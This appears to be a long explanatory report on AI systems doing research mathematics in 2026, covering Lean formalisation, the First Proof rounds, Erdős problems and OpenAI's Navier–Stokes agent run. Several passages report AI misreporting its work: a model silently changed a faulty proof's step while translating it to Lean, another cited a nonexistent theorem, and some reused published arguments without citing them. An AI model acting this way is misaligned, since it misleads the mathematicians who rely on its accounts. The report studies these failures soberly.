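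The order of the work also matters. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) first translates a paper's definitions and theorem statements, leaving the proofs blank. A language model compares each statement with the source and sends it back if the two differ. *LeanFlow* then locks the statements and proves them one by one from a queue, saving its progress. Locking prevents the prover from changing a lemma to make it easier, but the language model that approves the statements can make mistakes.

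Formalisation became much faster in 2026. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* describes a 21 June post in which Tao wrote that AI was completing almost every task in one of his number theory projects within hours. Weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks for the same kind of task. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, laughed in April when asked whether AI would help. De Moura says AI did the job in 11 days a few months later.

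Libraries of formal mathematics are growing too. The start-up Axiom Math used a group of agents to translate the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Before that, researchers had little formal algebraic geometry to build on. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the hard part was keeping the connections between thousands of results intact.

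These proofs are not always easy to reuse. Tao reported that AI proofs ran hundreds of lines longer than human ones and often used the wrong level of generality. Reading and organising them had become the slowest part of the work. In another project, an expert reviewed a theorem in algebraic geometry that Anthropic's Claude Code had formalised. At one point the proof should have shown that two quantities, A and B, are equal, but the model had proved only that B is zero if A is zero. That was enough for this theorem but is of little use to anyone who later needs the equality.

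### What a Lean check certifies

Lean cannot check that the statement in the code is the one a mathematician had in mind, and Lean's own reference manual warns users of this. On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
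- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Human review is most needed to check that the formal statements match the informal ones. In its *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository, OpenAI claims two results about the breakdown of smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, and identifies them with alternatives C and D in the official prize problem. An expert can compare the official statements with the Lean versions without reading the proof, but must also check the definitions that the Lean versions use.

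A formal theorem can also be true but weaker than the advertised result. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which it described as part of another prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit argues that the released Lean code, even if correct, proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem accepts that form only if the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, which Woit says OpenAI has not done.

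Compiling the code is the easiest test, but an incomplete proof can pass it. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof and lets the rest of the file compile with a warning. An author can also add the difficult part as an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Rute (2025) thought an axiom might be reasonable for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but said that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warned that contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem can make it look proved when it is not, since anything follows from a contradiction.

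A program called Comparator can catch many of these tricks by comparing the theorem that the code proves with a trusted copy of the statement. Buzzard recommended using it, together with a stricter "paranoid" mode, to check this and to check that the code does not rely on a kernel bug. When he wrote his post, nobody had run these tests on many of the results OpenAI released in October.

Kernel bugs are rare but do happen. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the problem. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, the security company Trail of Bits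 demonstrated another bug by making Lean display a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. That bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, according to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

Programmers guard against such bugs by writing separate versions of the kernel in different languages and running the same proof through each. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. This is a much stronger repeated check than asking one language model 16 times. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November passed several such kernels. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* answers all four of Buzzard's questions about the proof favourably.

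In practice, Lean proofs have been more reliable than unformalised ones, though the evidence is limited. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October and later withdrew three. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. Other errors may remain, because few people can have read so many manuscripts closely.

### Two different Navier–Stokes proofs

Lean checks only the formal proof, so a written proof that comes with it can still be wrong, though readers may assume that both were checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model's Lean version used the correct factorisation,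 (x − 1)²(x + 1), with no note of the change. Lean accepted it, which confirmed the theorem but left the error in the written proof.

Bastounis and his coauthors then compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with the accompanying Lean code and found two clear mismatches. One is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. The written version controls m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so Lean has checked a weaker lemma than the one in the paper. Both proofs sum infinitely many terms, one for each frequency. The terms in the written proof shrink with the third power of the frequency, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof makes them shrink with the fourth power, which requires an extra derivative.

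The other mismatch is in an argument that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds the effect of the pressure using one measure of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in the Lean proof also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place. The two proofs use different inequalities, and neither bound follows easily from the other.

These differences do not affect the correctness of the formal theorem, because Lean checked the whole proof using the formal versions of the lemmas. They matter more for a research programme, where other mathematicians reuse intermediate results. Someone who cites Lemma 8.6 as stated in the paper is relying on a claim that, as far as the comparison shows, Lean has not checked.

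Bastounis and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how AI systems usually translate proofs. The system writes a Lean version of a written argument and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards keeping the original reasoning. If the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not solve the problem, since somebody would still have to compare the two arguments.

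They also argue that faithfully translating mathematical texts in general is harder than the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. This suggests that no program could guarantee a faithful translation of every possible text, though experts could still translate a particular paper faithfully.

The paper does not claim that OpenAI's written proof is incorrect. Anders Hansen, one of its authors, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI also confirmed the mismatch, which the team had noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking. If OpenAI's explanation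 is right, Lean has checked one of the two proofs and people still have to check the other.

### A 940-page draft without a formal proof

Alessandro Masullo's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how people check a long argument that exists only in ordinary language. Masullo began in the first year of his PhD at Stanford and spent almost 12 years, without using AI, trying to prove the hypothesis for a wide family of related functions. Brian Conrad, his former adviser, had been reading the manuscript for months and sending comments. They planned to work on it for about another year and have more experts read it before making it public.

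On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI-assisted proof in Lean. Hours later, Stanford's Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's unfinished 940-page draft and asked mathematicians to check it. About eight hours after that, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

This does not show that AI readers did in eight hours what Conrad had failed to do in months. Conrad and Masullo knew the draft was incomplete. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Masullo had left a note on page 522 reminding himself to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. Vakil gave no details of the reported problems and declined to judge whether the overall strategy was sound. AI critics can clearly help search a long text, but experts still have to decide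 which of their objections are correct and whether the author can repair the gaps.

Masullo's proof remained unfinished at the beginning of December. On 24 November, mathematicians were still working through the draft, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Two days later, thezvi wrote in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that even by Masullo's account the draft was far from ready. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, an opinion piece from about 2 December, also describes substantive gaps. A formal version would have marked each missing proof, but to write one, Masullo or somebody else would have had to work out many more details.

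### Choosing what to prove

A verifier does not show which true lemmas are worth proving, so the arithmetic of retrying has limits. Suppose a proof requires 20 choices between two directions, which gives about a million possible routes, and every lemma in both directions is true. If only one route leads to the theorem, and nothing indicates which choices were good until the end, even a perfect verifier will not narrow the search. Mathematicians and AI systems need another way to judge whether they are making progress.

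An anonymous reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) similarly argues that human mathematicians had already found a promising path to the Navier–Stokes result, so AI agents could explore it with a verifier to reject their mistakes. The reader sees no comparable path for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly.

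## How AI systems have done on open research questions

Most tests of AI on research mathematics start after somebody has chosen what to prove. The AI system receives a precise statement and has to prove it, disprove it or give up. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao writes the claim that AI can do such work as a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks at some success rate. People can accept or reject the claim depending on how each "some" is filled in, so anyone reporting a test needs to state the cost, the human help and the failures as well as the successes.

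Tao mentions First Proof, which uses problems from mathematicians' unpublished work, as an independent assessment of this kind.

### Lemmas from unpublished papers

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten questions in February 2026. Each question came up in one author's research, and that author had a proof of about five pages or less that had never been on the internet. Most were lemmas from larger works whose main results the authors considered beyond the AI systems of the time. They thought a typical mathematician might create and answer a few such questions a year.

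Two publicly available models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI thought that at least six of the solutions from an unreleased model were probably correct, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. Human experts had worked alongside OpenAI's model, although the rules did not allow human mathematical input. Two out of ten is therefore the clearest figure from this round for AI working alone.

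For the second round, the organisers ran all the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how four systems were tested on ten new problems whose human proofs were at most eight pages long. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call AI models many times to divide up a problem and check the work. Each system had one attempt and up to 24 hours, without human help.

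The choice of problems made the test harder in some ways and easier in others. Contributors first tried their problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. This removed some easy problems. But the eight-page limit also removed problems with long proofs, and people had already solved every problem on the list.

Thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A solution with a mathematical error could pass only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the error without anyone checking the correction.

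Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, had six passing solutions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, had five each, and Princeton's harness had one. In total, 17 of the 39 solutions passed. ProofCouncil produced no solution to problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service.

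### Months of human work for eleven dollars

Before the test, the contributors described how hard their problems had been. Seven of the ten descriptions include an estimate of working time, which the table compares with the results.

| Problem | Human time | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
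| 10, operator algebras | 2 to 3 weeks for a strong graduate student (estimate) | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random processes | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattices | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |
| 2, discrete geometry | About 4 years, on and off, for an earlier version | 3 of 4 |

Problem 4 took its contributor, Larry Guth, the equivalent of three or four full working days, yet none of the systems made substantial progress on it. Problem 6 took two mathematicians several months, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Seven problems are too few to estimate a trend, but they show how poorly the time a problem takes people can predict whether an AI system will solve it.

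The AI systems also had less to do on problem 6 than the months spent on it suggest. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent the summer of 2020 on a larger conjecture and proved only a special case. They returned to it for a few weeks in 2023 and realised that they could prove a stronger result. The AI systems received a precise statement to prove, so they did not have to work out how much was true.

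Problem 2 is even less comparable to four years of work. Richard Schwartz had already proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined into a loop with a half-twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. He asked the systems about a version in which the pieces of the strip can stretch, and he expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve it fairly quickly. All three successful systems adapted his published argument, and two did so without citing it.

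Problem 5, on whether a certain random process can have more than one long-run equilibrium, is better evidence of originality. ProofCouncil proved that it cannot, using a different approach from the human proof, and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees considered the proof essentially flawless.

One of the seven successes, on Problem 3, was a partial answer. The problem takes a weighted sum of random zeros and ones, each equal to one with probability p, and asks for which values of p the sum is at least its average with probability at least p. The contributors had an answer only for extremely small p, because a full solution might be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil found new values of p that work, but it did not find the connection to the conjecture, which the contributors considered their main idea.

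The failures were often hard to spot. Many solutions were very detailed on routine steps but gave little justification for the hardest one. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper by Guth for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

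Spending more did not always help. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost $117. The California harness used the same model and cost $4,799, about 41 times as much, but had the same number of passing solutions. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 and had one more, even though it had no solution to problem 6.

### The October round

The third round, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and penalised wrong answers, so a system could do better by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong answer. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, which again had one attempt at each problem and no further interaction.

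GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, now using Astra and several other models, solved nine for $1,888. The two extra solutions therefore cost about $930 each, compared with about $5 each for Astra's seven. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, if we ignore poor writing and missing citations.

The other systems did less well. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, another academic harness built partly on Astra, solved four. Siege, from Anthropic, solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download and run. It solved none and cost about $2,000.

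Siege's total is low, but three of the five answers it did submit were correct, whereas Astra gave no warning with its three failures.

OpenAI's best public model solved five problems in June and seven in October, but the problems were different and each round had only ten. If Astra had a fixed chance of solving a problem of this kind, seven successes out of ten would be compatible with a chance from about 35% to 93%. The nine problems ProofCouncil solved are strong evidence that AI systems can often prove research lemmas of this length, but they give little information about theorems whose proofs need hundreds of pages.

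### What a person can add

First Proof excludes human help, so it cannot measure how much a few hints might change the result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a direct comparison. Three mathematicians wanted a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a theorem that identifies ordinary projective space by a property of its curvature. Shigefumi Mori's original 1979 proof temporarily moves the problem into a form of arithmetic based on prime numbers. The mathematicians wanted an algebraic proof that stayed in the original setting.

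GPT-6 Astra Pro, used in an ordinary chat window, failed to find a proof even after many rounds of mathematical guidance. Pharos, an agent system built on GPT-6 Astra, then found one in 19 hours and 57 minutes without human intervention. With expert hints at the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes, about 42% less time. Pharos records verified facts in a network called a fact graph. Its worker agents spend one to two hours on each fact and take on harder facts than those of an earlier system, Danus, which spent about ten minutes on each.

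Pharos had verified 273 facts by the end of the run without hints, and the final proof used only four of them. The rest may still have helped by ruling out other routes, but a system that has to find its own way can do a lot of correct work that its proof doesn't need. The example also supports the view that a good harness can let a model solve a problem it fails to solve in ordinary conversation, although the mathematicians had already decided which theorem to prove and what kind of proof they wanted.

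A person can also contribute by working out which theorem to prove. *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) answers a question about maps that never stretch distances by more than a fixed factor. The author credits GPT-6 Astra with the whole proof of a central proposition, including the statement of the lemma behind it. Months earlier, the author had found, without AI, a lower bound on a quantity that measures certain sets. The final proof does not need this bound, but it was essential for guessing the right theorem.

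The author then asked Astra for lower bounds on the same quantity for specific sets. Astra did not find the author's bound, but could prove it when given the statement. This is one mathematician's experience with one problem, but it shows the ability to find a result separately from the ability to prove it, which a finished proof usually doesn't. Google's AI co-mathematician, introduced in May 2026, is designed for such joint work, so its successes would reflect the combined ability of a mathematician and an AI system.

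### Erdős problems

The Erdős problems provide a large set of questions that were open when AI systems tried them, so nobody had to keep solutions secret. Even an unimpressive correct answer is useful. However, we rarely know how much time has been spent on a particular problem.

Google DeepMind researchers ran Aletheia, their system that generates, checks and revises proofs, on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. It produced 212 answers that looked promising, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them. Of these, 137 were wrong. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the question that Erdős did not intend, which often made it trivial. In total, almost 94% of the judged answers were wrong or did not answer the intended question.

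Of the 13 useful answers that remained, eight were already in the literature but missing from the database. The other five, or 0.7% of the 700 problems, appeared to be new solutions by AI alone. Finding a forgotten solution is valuable to mathematicians, but it tests an AI's ability to search the literature more than its ability to prove new results.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős uses a smaller, fixed set of 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) within the fixed budget. All attempts together produced five reported solutions (7%). The second figure includes more attempts, so it is a better guide to what AI can eventually solve than to what one run will achieve.

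With only two successes, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, a range that includes both Aletheia's rate and Tao's earlier estimate of 1% to 2%. The problem lists also differ, and later ones may be harder because AI has already solved some of the easier problems. A model can therefore improve a lot without its success rate on the remaining Erdős problems rising much.

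Astra scored 70% on First Proof and 3% on this set, which is the clearest evidence in these tests that the type of problem matters. Every First Proof problem has a fairly short solution that a person has already found. Some of the Erdős problems may need long proofs or new ideas, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a result on a much better-known Erdős problem. According to Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had resolved a "somewhat famous" problem. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points one unit apart in a row gives n − 1 such pairs, but other arrangements give more.

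A square grid does well because many of its points are the same distance apart. The square of the distance between two grid points is a² + b², where a and b are the horizontal and vertical steps. Some numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example,

65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7²

Choosing a number with many such sums gives many pairs at the same distance, and rescaling the grid makes that distance one unit. The number of pairs is then about

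n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a positive constant. The exponent is above 1, but it slowly falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that for any fixed exponent above 1, the count would eventually fall below n raised to that exponent.

OpenAI's model found arrangements of n points in which the number of pairs at distance one exceeds n raised to a fixed power above 1, however large n is. The key was the grid's connection to number theory. Squared distances in the grid are sums of two squares, which are closely connected to factorisation among the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of larger number systems, in which many more differences between numbers can have length one. It then turned these numbers into points in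 the plane.

Mathematicians already had the theory of these larger number systems. The model's achievement was to apply it to a question that students can understand without any number theory. This matches a route Tao and Grant Sanderson had described, in which a model with broad knowledge finds a connection that specialists have missed. The maximum number of unit distances is still unknown, with a large gap between the new arrangements and the best known upper limit of about n^(4/3).

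The conjecture had stood for 80 years, but mathematicians who believed it would have spent their time trying to prove it. Its age is therefore a poor measure of how long someone who knows the right number theory would need to find this counterexample if they were looking for one.

### Ten results, then hundreds

Around the beginning of August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. Mathematicians had made no progress on any of them for at least a decade, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. The announced results included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which are groups that cannot be approximated by permutations of finite sets. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, considered the ten results more significant than the unit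 distance counterexample.

OpenAI said that the mathematical arguments came from Astra, and that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its published prices. People then worked with the model to turn its arguments into papers, and the model translated each one into Lean.

However, the company did not publish a full list of the problems it had tried. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the model also tried other major problems without success, and that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem. The $2,000 figure therefore covers only successful searches, and we can't use it to work out the average cost per solution with failed searches included.

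After OpenAI's announcement, two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable, reportedly solved at least one of the ten problems in ordinary chat sessions by proving that non-sofic groups exist. This may mean that older models could already have solved many problems that nobody had given them. But these later attempts were easier, because it helps to know that a problem has a solution and whether the answer is yes or no.

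On 6 October, OpenAI published a far larger set of results from another internal model. Hindustan Times reports 722 papers in 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. Understanding AI counts 706 "significant results". The figures count different things, and a group can contain several papers about the same mathematics. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, too few to account for the difference.

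If each of the 372 groups solved one of the 4,000 problems, the success rate would be about 9%. This estimate is more useful than a list of successes, but it is rough because OpenAI chose the problems, some groups may contain only partial answers, and independent mathematicians had not checked all the papers. Dividing the 722 papers by 4,000 would give about 18%, but would count some problems more than once.

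Many of the papers came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, all without Lean proofs. These make up 0.4% of the release, but the share of papers with errors could be higher.

The release also left fewer unsolved problems for future tests. When a company solves and publishes hundreds of problems at once, other researchers can no longer use them to test how a system works on an unsolved question. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had just asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, but OpenAI declined, saying it needed such problems to evaluate its models.

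### Kakeya, fast algorithms and Yang–Mills

On 26 October, OpenAI claimed three results that would each be worth a major research programme. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture says roughly that a set containing a line segment in every direction cannot have a smaller dimension than the space around it, even if its volume is zero. Mathematicians had previously proved it in up to three dimensions.

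Another is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a standard kind of logic puzzle. The puzzle has n statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of the statements. Trying every combination of true and false takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Some algorithms need fewer, but the hypothesis says that the number must still grow exponentially with n. A disproof would undermine the many results about the limits of algorithms that assume the hypothesis. It would not by itself show that a computer can solve such puzzles quickly, so P versus NP would remain open.

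OpenAI released the model's output for both results, according to Hindustan Times, so that specialists could begin checking them. It withheld the written argument for the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe the forces between elementary particles, but mathematicians have never made it fully rigorous. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence, while the official prize problem also asks for a proof of a *mass gap*, meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a positive mass.

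A committee of five physicists was deciding what to do with the Yang–Mills proof. As of early November, they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Peter Woit objects that the theorem is too weak to count towards the prize, even if the proof is correct.

These three claims should therefore carry different weights. Specialists can check the Kakeya and Exponential Time Hypothesis arguments line by line and could quickly find an error in either. They cannot check the written Yang–Mills proof, which only a committee has seen. Its length suggests that AI systems can produce arguments as long as those of a large research programme, but it is not evidence that the proof is sound.

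### Success rates without the failures

Tao's warning about seeing only the successes applies to the August announcement, which lists ten successes but not the number of problems OpenAI tried. The model may have solved half of those problems or 1% of them.

Leaving out failed attempts also makes the cost look lower. Suppose each attempt costs $200 and one in 20 succeeds. Ten successful attempts would cost $2,000 on their own, but getting them would take about 200 attempts and $40,000. That could still be cheap compared with years of a mathematician's salary, but a low cost per published proof does not mean that any particular proof would cost little.

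*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) proposes testing models on a random sample from OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures that human mathematicians stated in papers. With a random sample, nobody can choose the problems that seem to suit AI, and failures are counted along with successes. The sample still leaves out questions that nobody has stated precisely, and these may take up much of a research programme.

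On research lemmas with known proofs of up to 12 pages, the best single model solved 70% in October and the best harness solved 90%. On open problems, Aletheia found new solutions to 0.7%, Astra solved 3% within Epoch's budget, and the model behind the October release solved perhaps 9%, though that last figure depends on OpenAI's own choice of problems. None of these rates applies to the Kakeya conjecture or Yang–Mills, where the number of attempts is unknown.

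The human times are even harder to establish. First Proof directly reports AI systems solving problems that took people hours, days, four to five weeks and, in one case, four to five months. For the open problems, the available figures are mostly calendar time, such as 80 years for unit distance and a decade or more for each of the August results.

Kakeya is probably the strongest candidate for an AI result equivalent to years of work, because many specialists had worked on it directly and a correct proof in every dimension would complete their programme. But they had also published methods and partial results that a model could learn from. The AI proof therefore relies partly on their work, and we cannot count all the time they spent as work the model did by itself.

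## Navier–Stokes: ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI published how many agents it used for its September 2026 proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, how long the agents ran and how much they wrote. The figures allow a rough comparison with the years mathematicians spend on a research programme.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The prize question concerns an idealised fluid that moves in three dimensions, cannot be compressed, and has *viscosity*, an internal friction that evens out differences in speed. Mathematicians want to know whether such a fluid, if it starts out moving smoothly, can reach infinite speed within a finite time. They call this a *blowup*.

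Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the equations always have solutions in a weaker sense, but not that these solutions stay smooth. Mathematicians settled the two-dimensional case decades ago. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that in three dimensions, the main quantity they can bound is the fluid's total energy. A bound on energy does not rule out whirls that keep getting smaller and faster.

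The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts an answer to any of four versions of the problem. Versions A and B ask for a proof that smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on them. Versions C and D ask for a flow that breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force, such as stirring. In A and C the fluid fills all of space, while in B and D its motion repeats at regular intervals in space.

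OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* answers C and D. For every positive viscosity, it constructs a fluid that starts at rest and a smooth force that acts on a limited region for a limited time. The fluid's energy stays bounded, but its speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. A and B remain open because smooth flows might stay smooth without an external force.

### A smooth force and an infinite speed

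OpenAI's system had to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth. Finding a force for any given flow is easy, because a mathematician can put the velocities into the equations and call whatever is left over the force. But if the speed becomes infinite, that force usually does too.

The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and gets thinner. Let τ be the time left before the blowup and h a fixed positive number below 1/100. The radius of the vortex's core shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), while its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). Energy depends on volume and the square of speed, so the core's energy behaves like

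τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h)

The core's energy tends to zero. When the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the speed rises slightly more than tenfold, but the core shrinks so much that its energy falls almost tenfold.

The equations do not balance in the ring where the core joins the calmer fluid around it, and the force needed to balance them would become infinite. The construction therefore adds small waves, called *pulses*, to the ring. Layers of fluid at different radii move at different speeds, and this *shear* amplifies each pulse until viscosity damps it. The pulses carry momentum, and together they cancel the part of the imbalance that would become infinite. This leaves smaller errors, which further rounds of correction reduce until the remaining force is smooth.

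These parts depend closely on one another. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain that the pulses can carry momentum only in certain combinations of directions. Whoever designs the vortex therefore has to know what the pulses can do, because the vortex must have an imbalance that they can cancel and enough shear to amplify them.

### What the agents and researchers did

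OpenAI started training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they responded by trying the model on all the open prize problems and a few others.

The researchers divided the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could send messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received versions A and B, and others received versions C and D.

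They also set problems they considered easier. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours. The agents' answer, in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, is a flow that starts smooth and blows up without any outside force.

This result surprised the researchers and led them to move agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and include the Euler solution in the prompts. When training produced a better version of the model, they switched the agents to it. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

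The group that found the proof had received this guidance and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise the proof and check it in Lean.

OpenAI says the ideas passed between groups came from the agents' own intermediate results. But people chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes promising, and decided when to pool ideas. Mathematicians make similar decisions throughout a research programme, and this run doesn't show whether the agents could have made them alone. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof as joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

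### What the numbers mean

OpenAI says the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. The table divides these totals among 10,000 agents.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10,000 × 88 | 880,000 |
| Working years | 880,000 ÷ 2,000 hours | 440 |
| Tokens per agent | 130 billion ÷ 10,000 | 13 million |
| Tokens per agent per second | 13 million ÷ 88 hours | 41 |
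| Messages per agent | 2.7 million ÷ 10,000 | 270, or one every 20 minutes |
| Tokens per message | 130 billion ÷ 2.7 million | 48,000 |

The figure of 880,000 agent-hours is probably too high. OpenAI counts the 88 hours from the launch of the first agents, but it moved many agents to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result. If the Euler run began immediately and the large group reached full size only when that run ended, 10,000 agents would have worked for 38 hours, or 380,000 agent-hours (190 working years). The 130 billion tokens may also include work by other groups, in which case agents in the successful group wrote fewer than 13 million tokens each on average.

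Even with an exact count of agent-hours, we could not say how long people would have needed. At 41 tokens per second, an agent writes about 110,000 words an hour, the length of a long novel. Much of that is trial and error that a mathematician would do silently or skip. The agents were also copies of one model, so many of them probably tried the same ideas. On the other hand, an agent can do a calculation in minutes that would take a person days. The 440 years could therefore be far more or far less time than people would need.

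Token counts don't give a reliable estimate of how long the Navier–Stokes work would take people either. Nvidia's system used about 707 million tokens on six Olympiad problems, or 118 million per problem, and the Navier–Stokes run used about 1,100 times as many as that average. If tokens rise in proportion to human time, and each Olympiad problem takes a person 1.5 hours, the run corresponds to about 1,650 hours, or ten months of full-time work. But Holmes and Schmitt found that GPT-5.4's token use on Project Euler grew more slowly than human time, with an exponent of 0.64, which would raise the estimate to more than 40 years. Both estimates are unreliable because the systems differ and Holmes and Schmitt's data cover only problems that take people hours.

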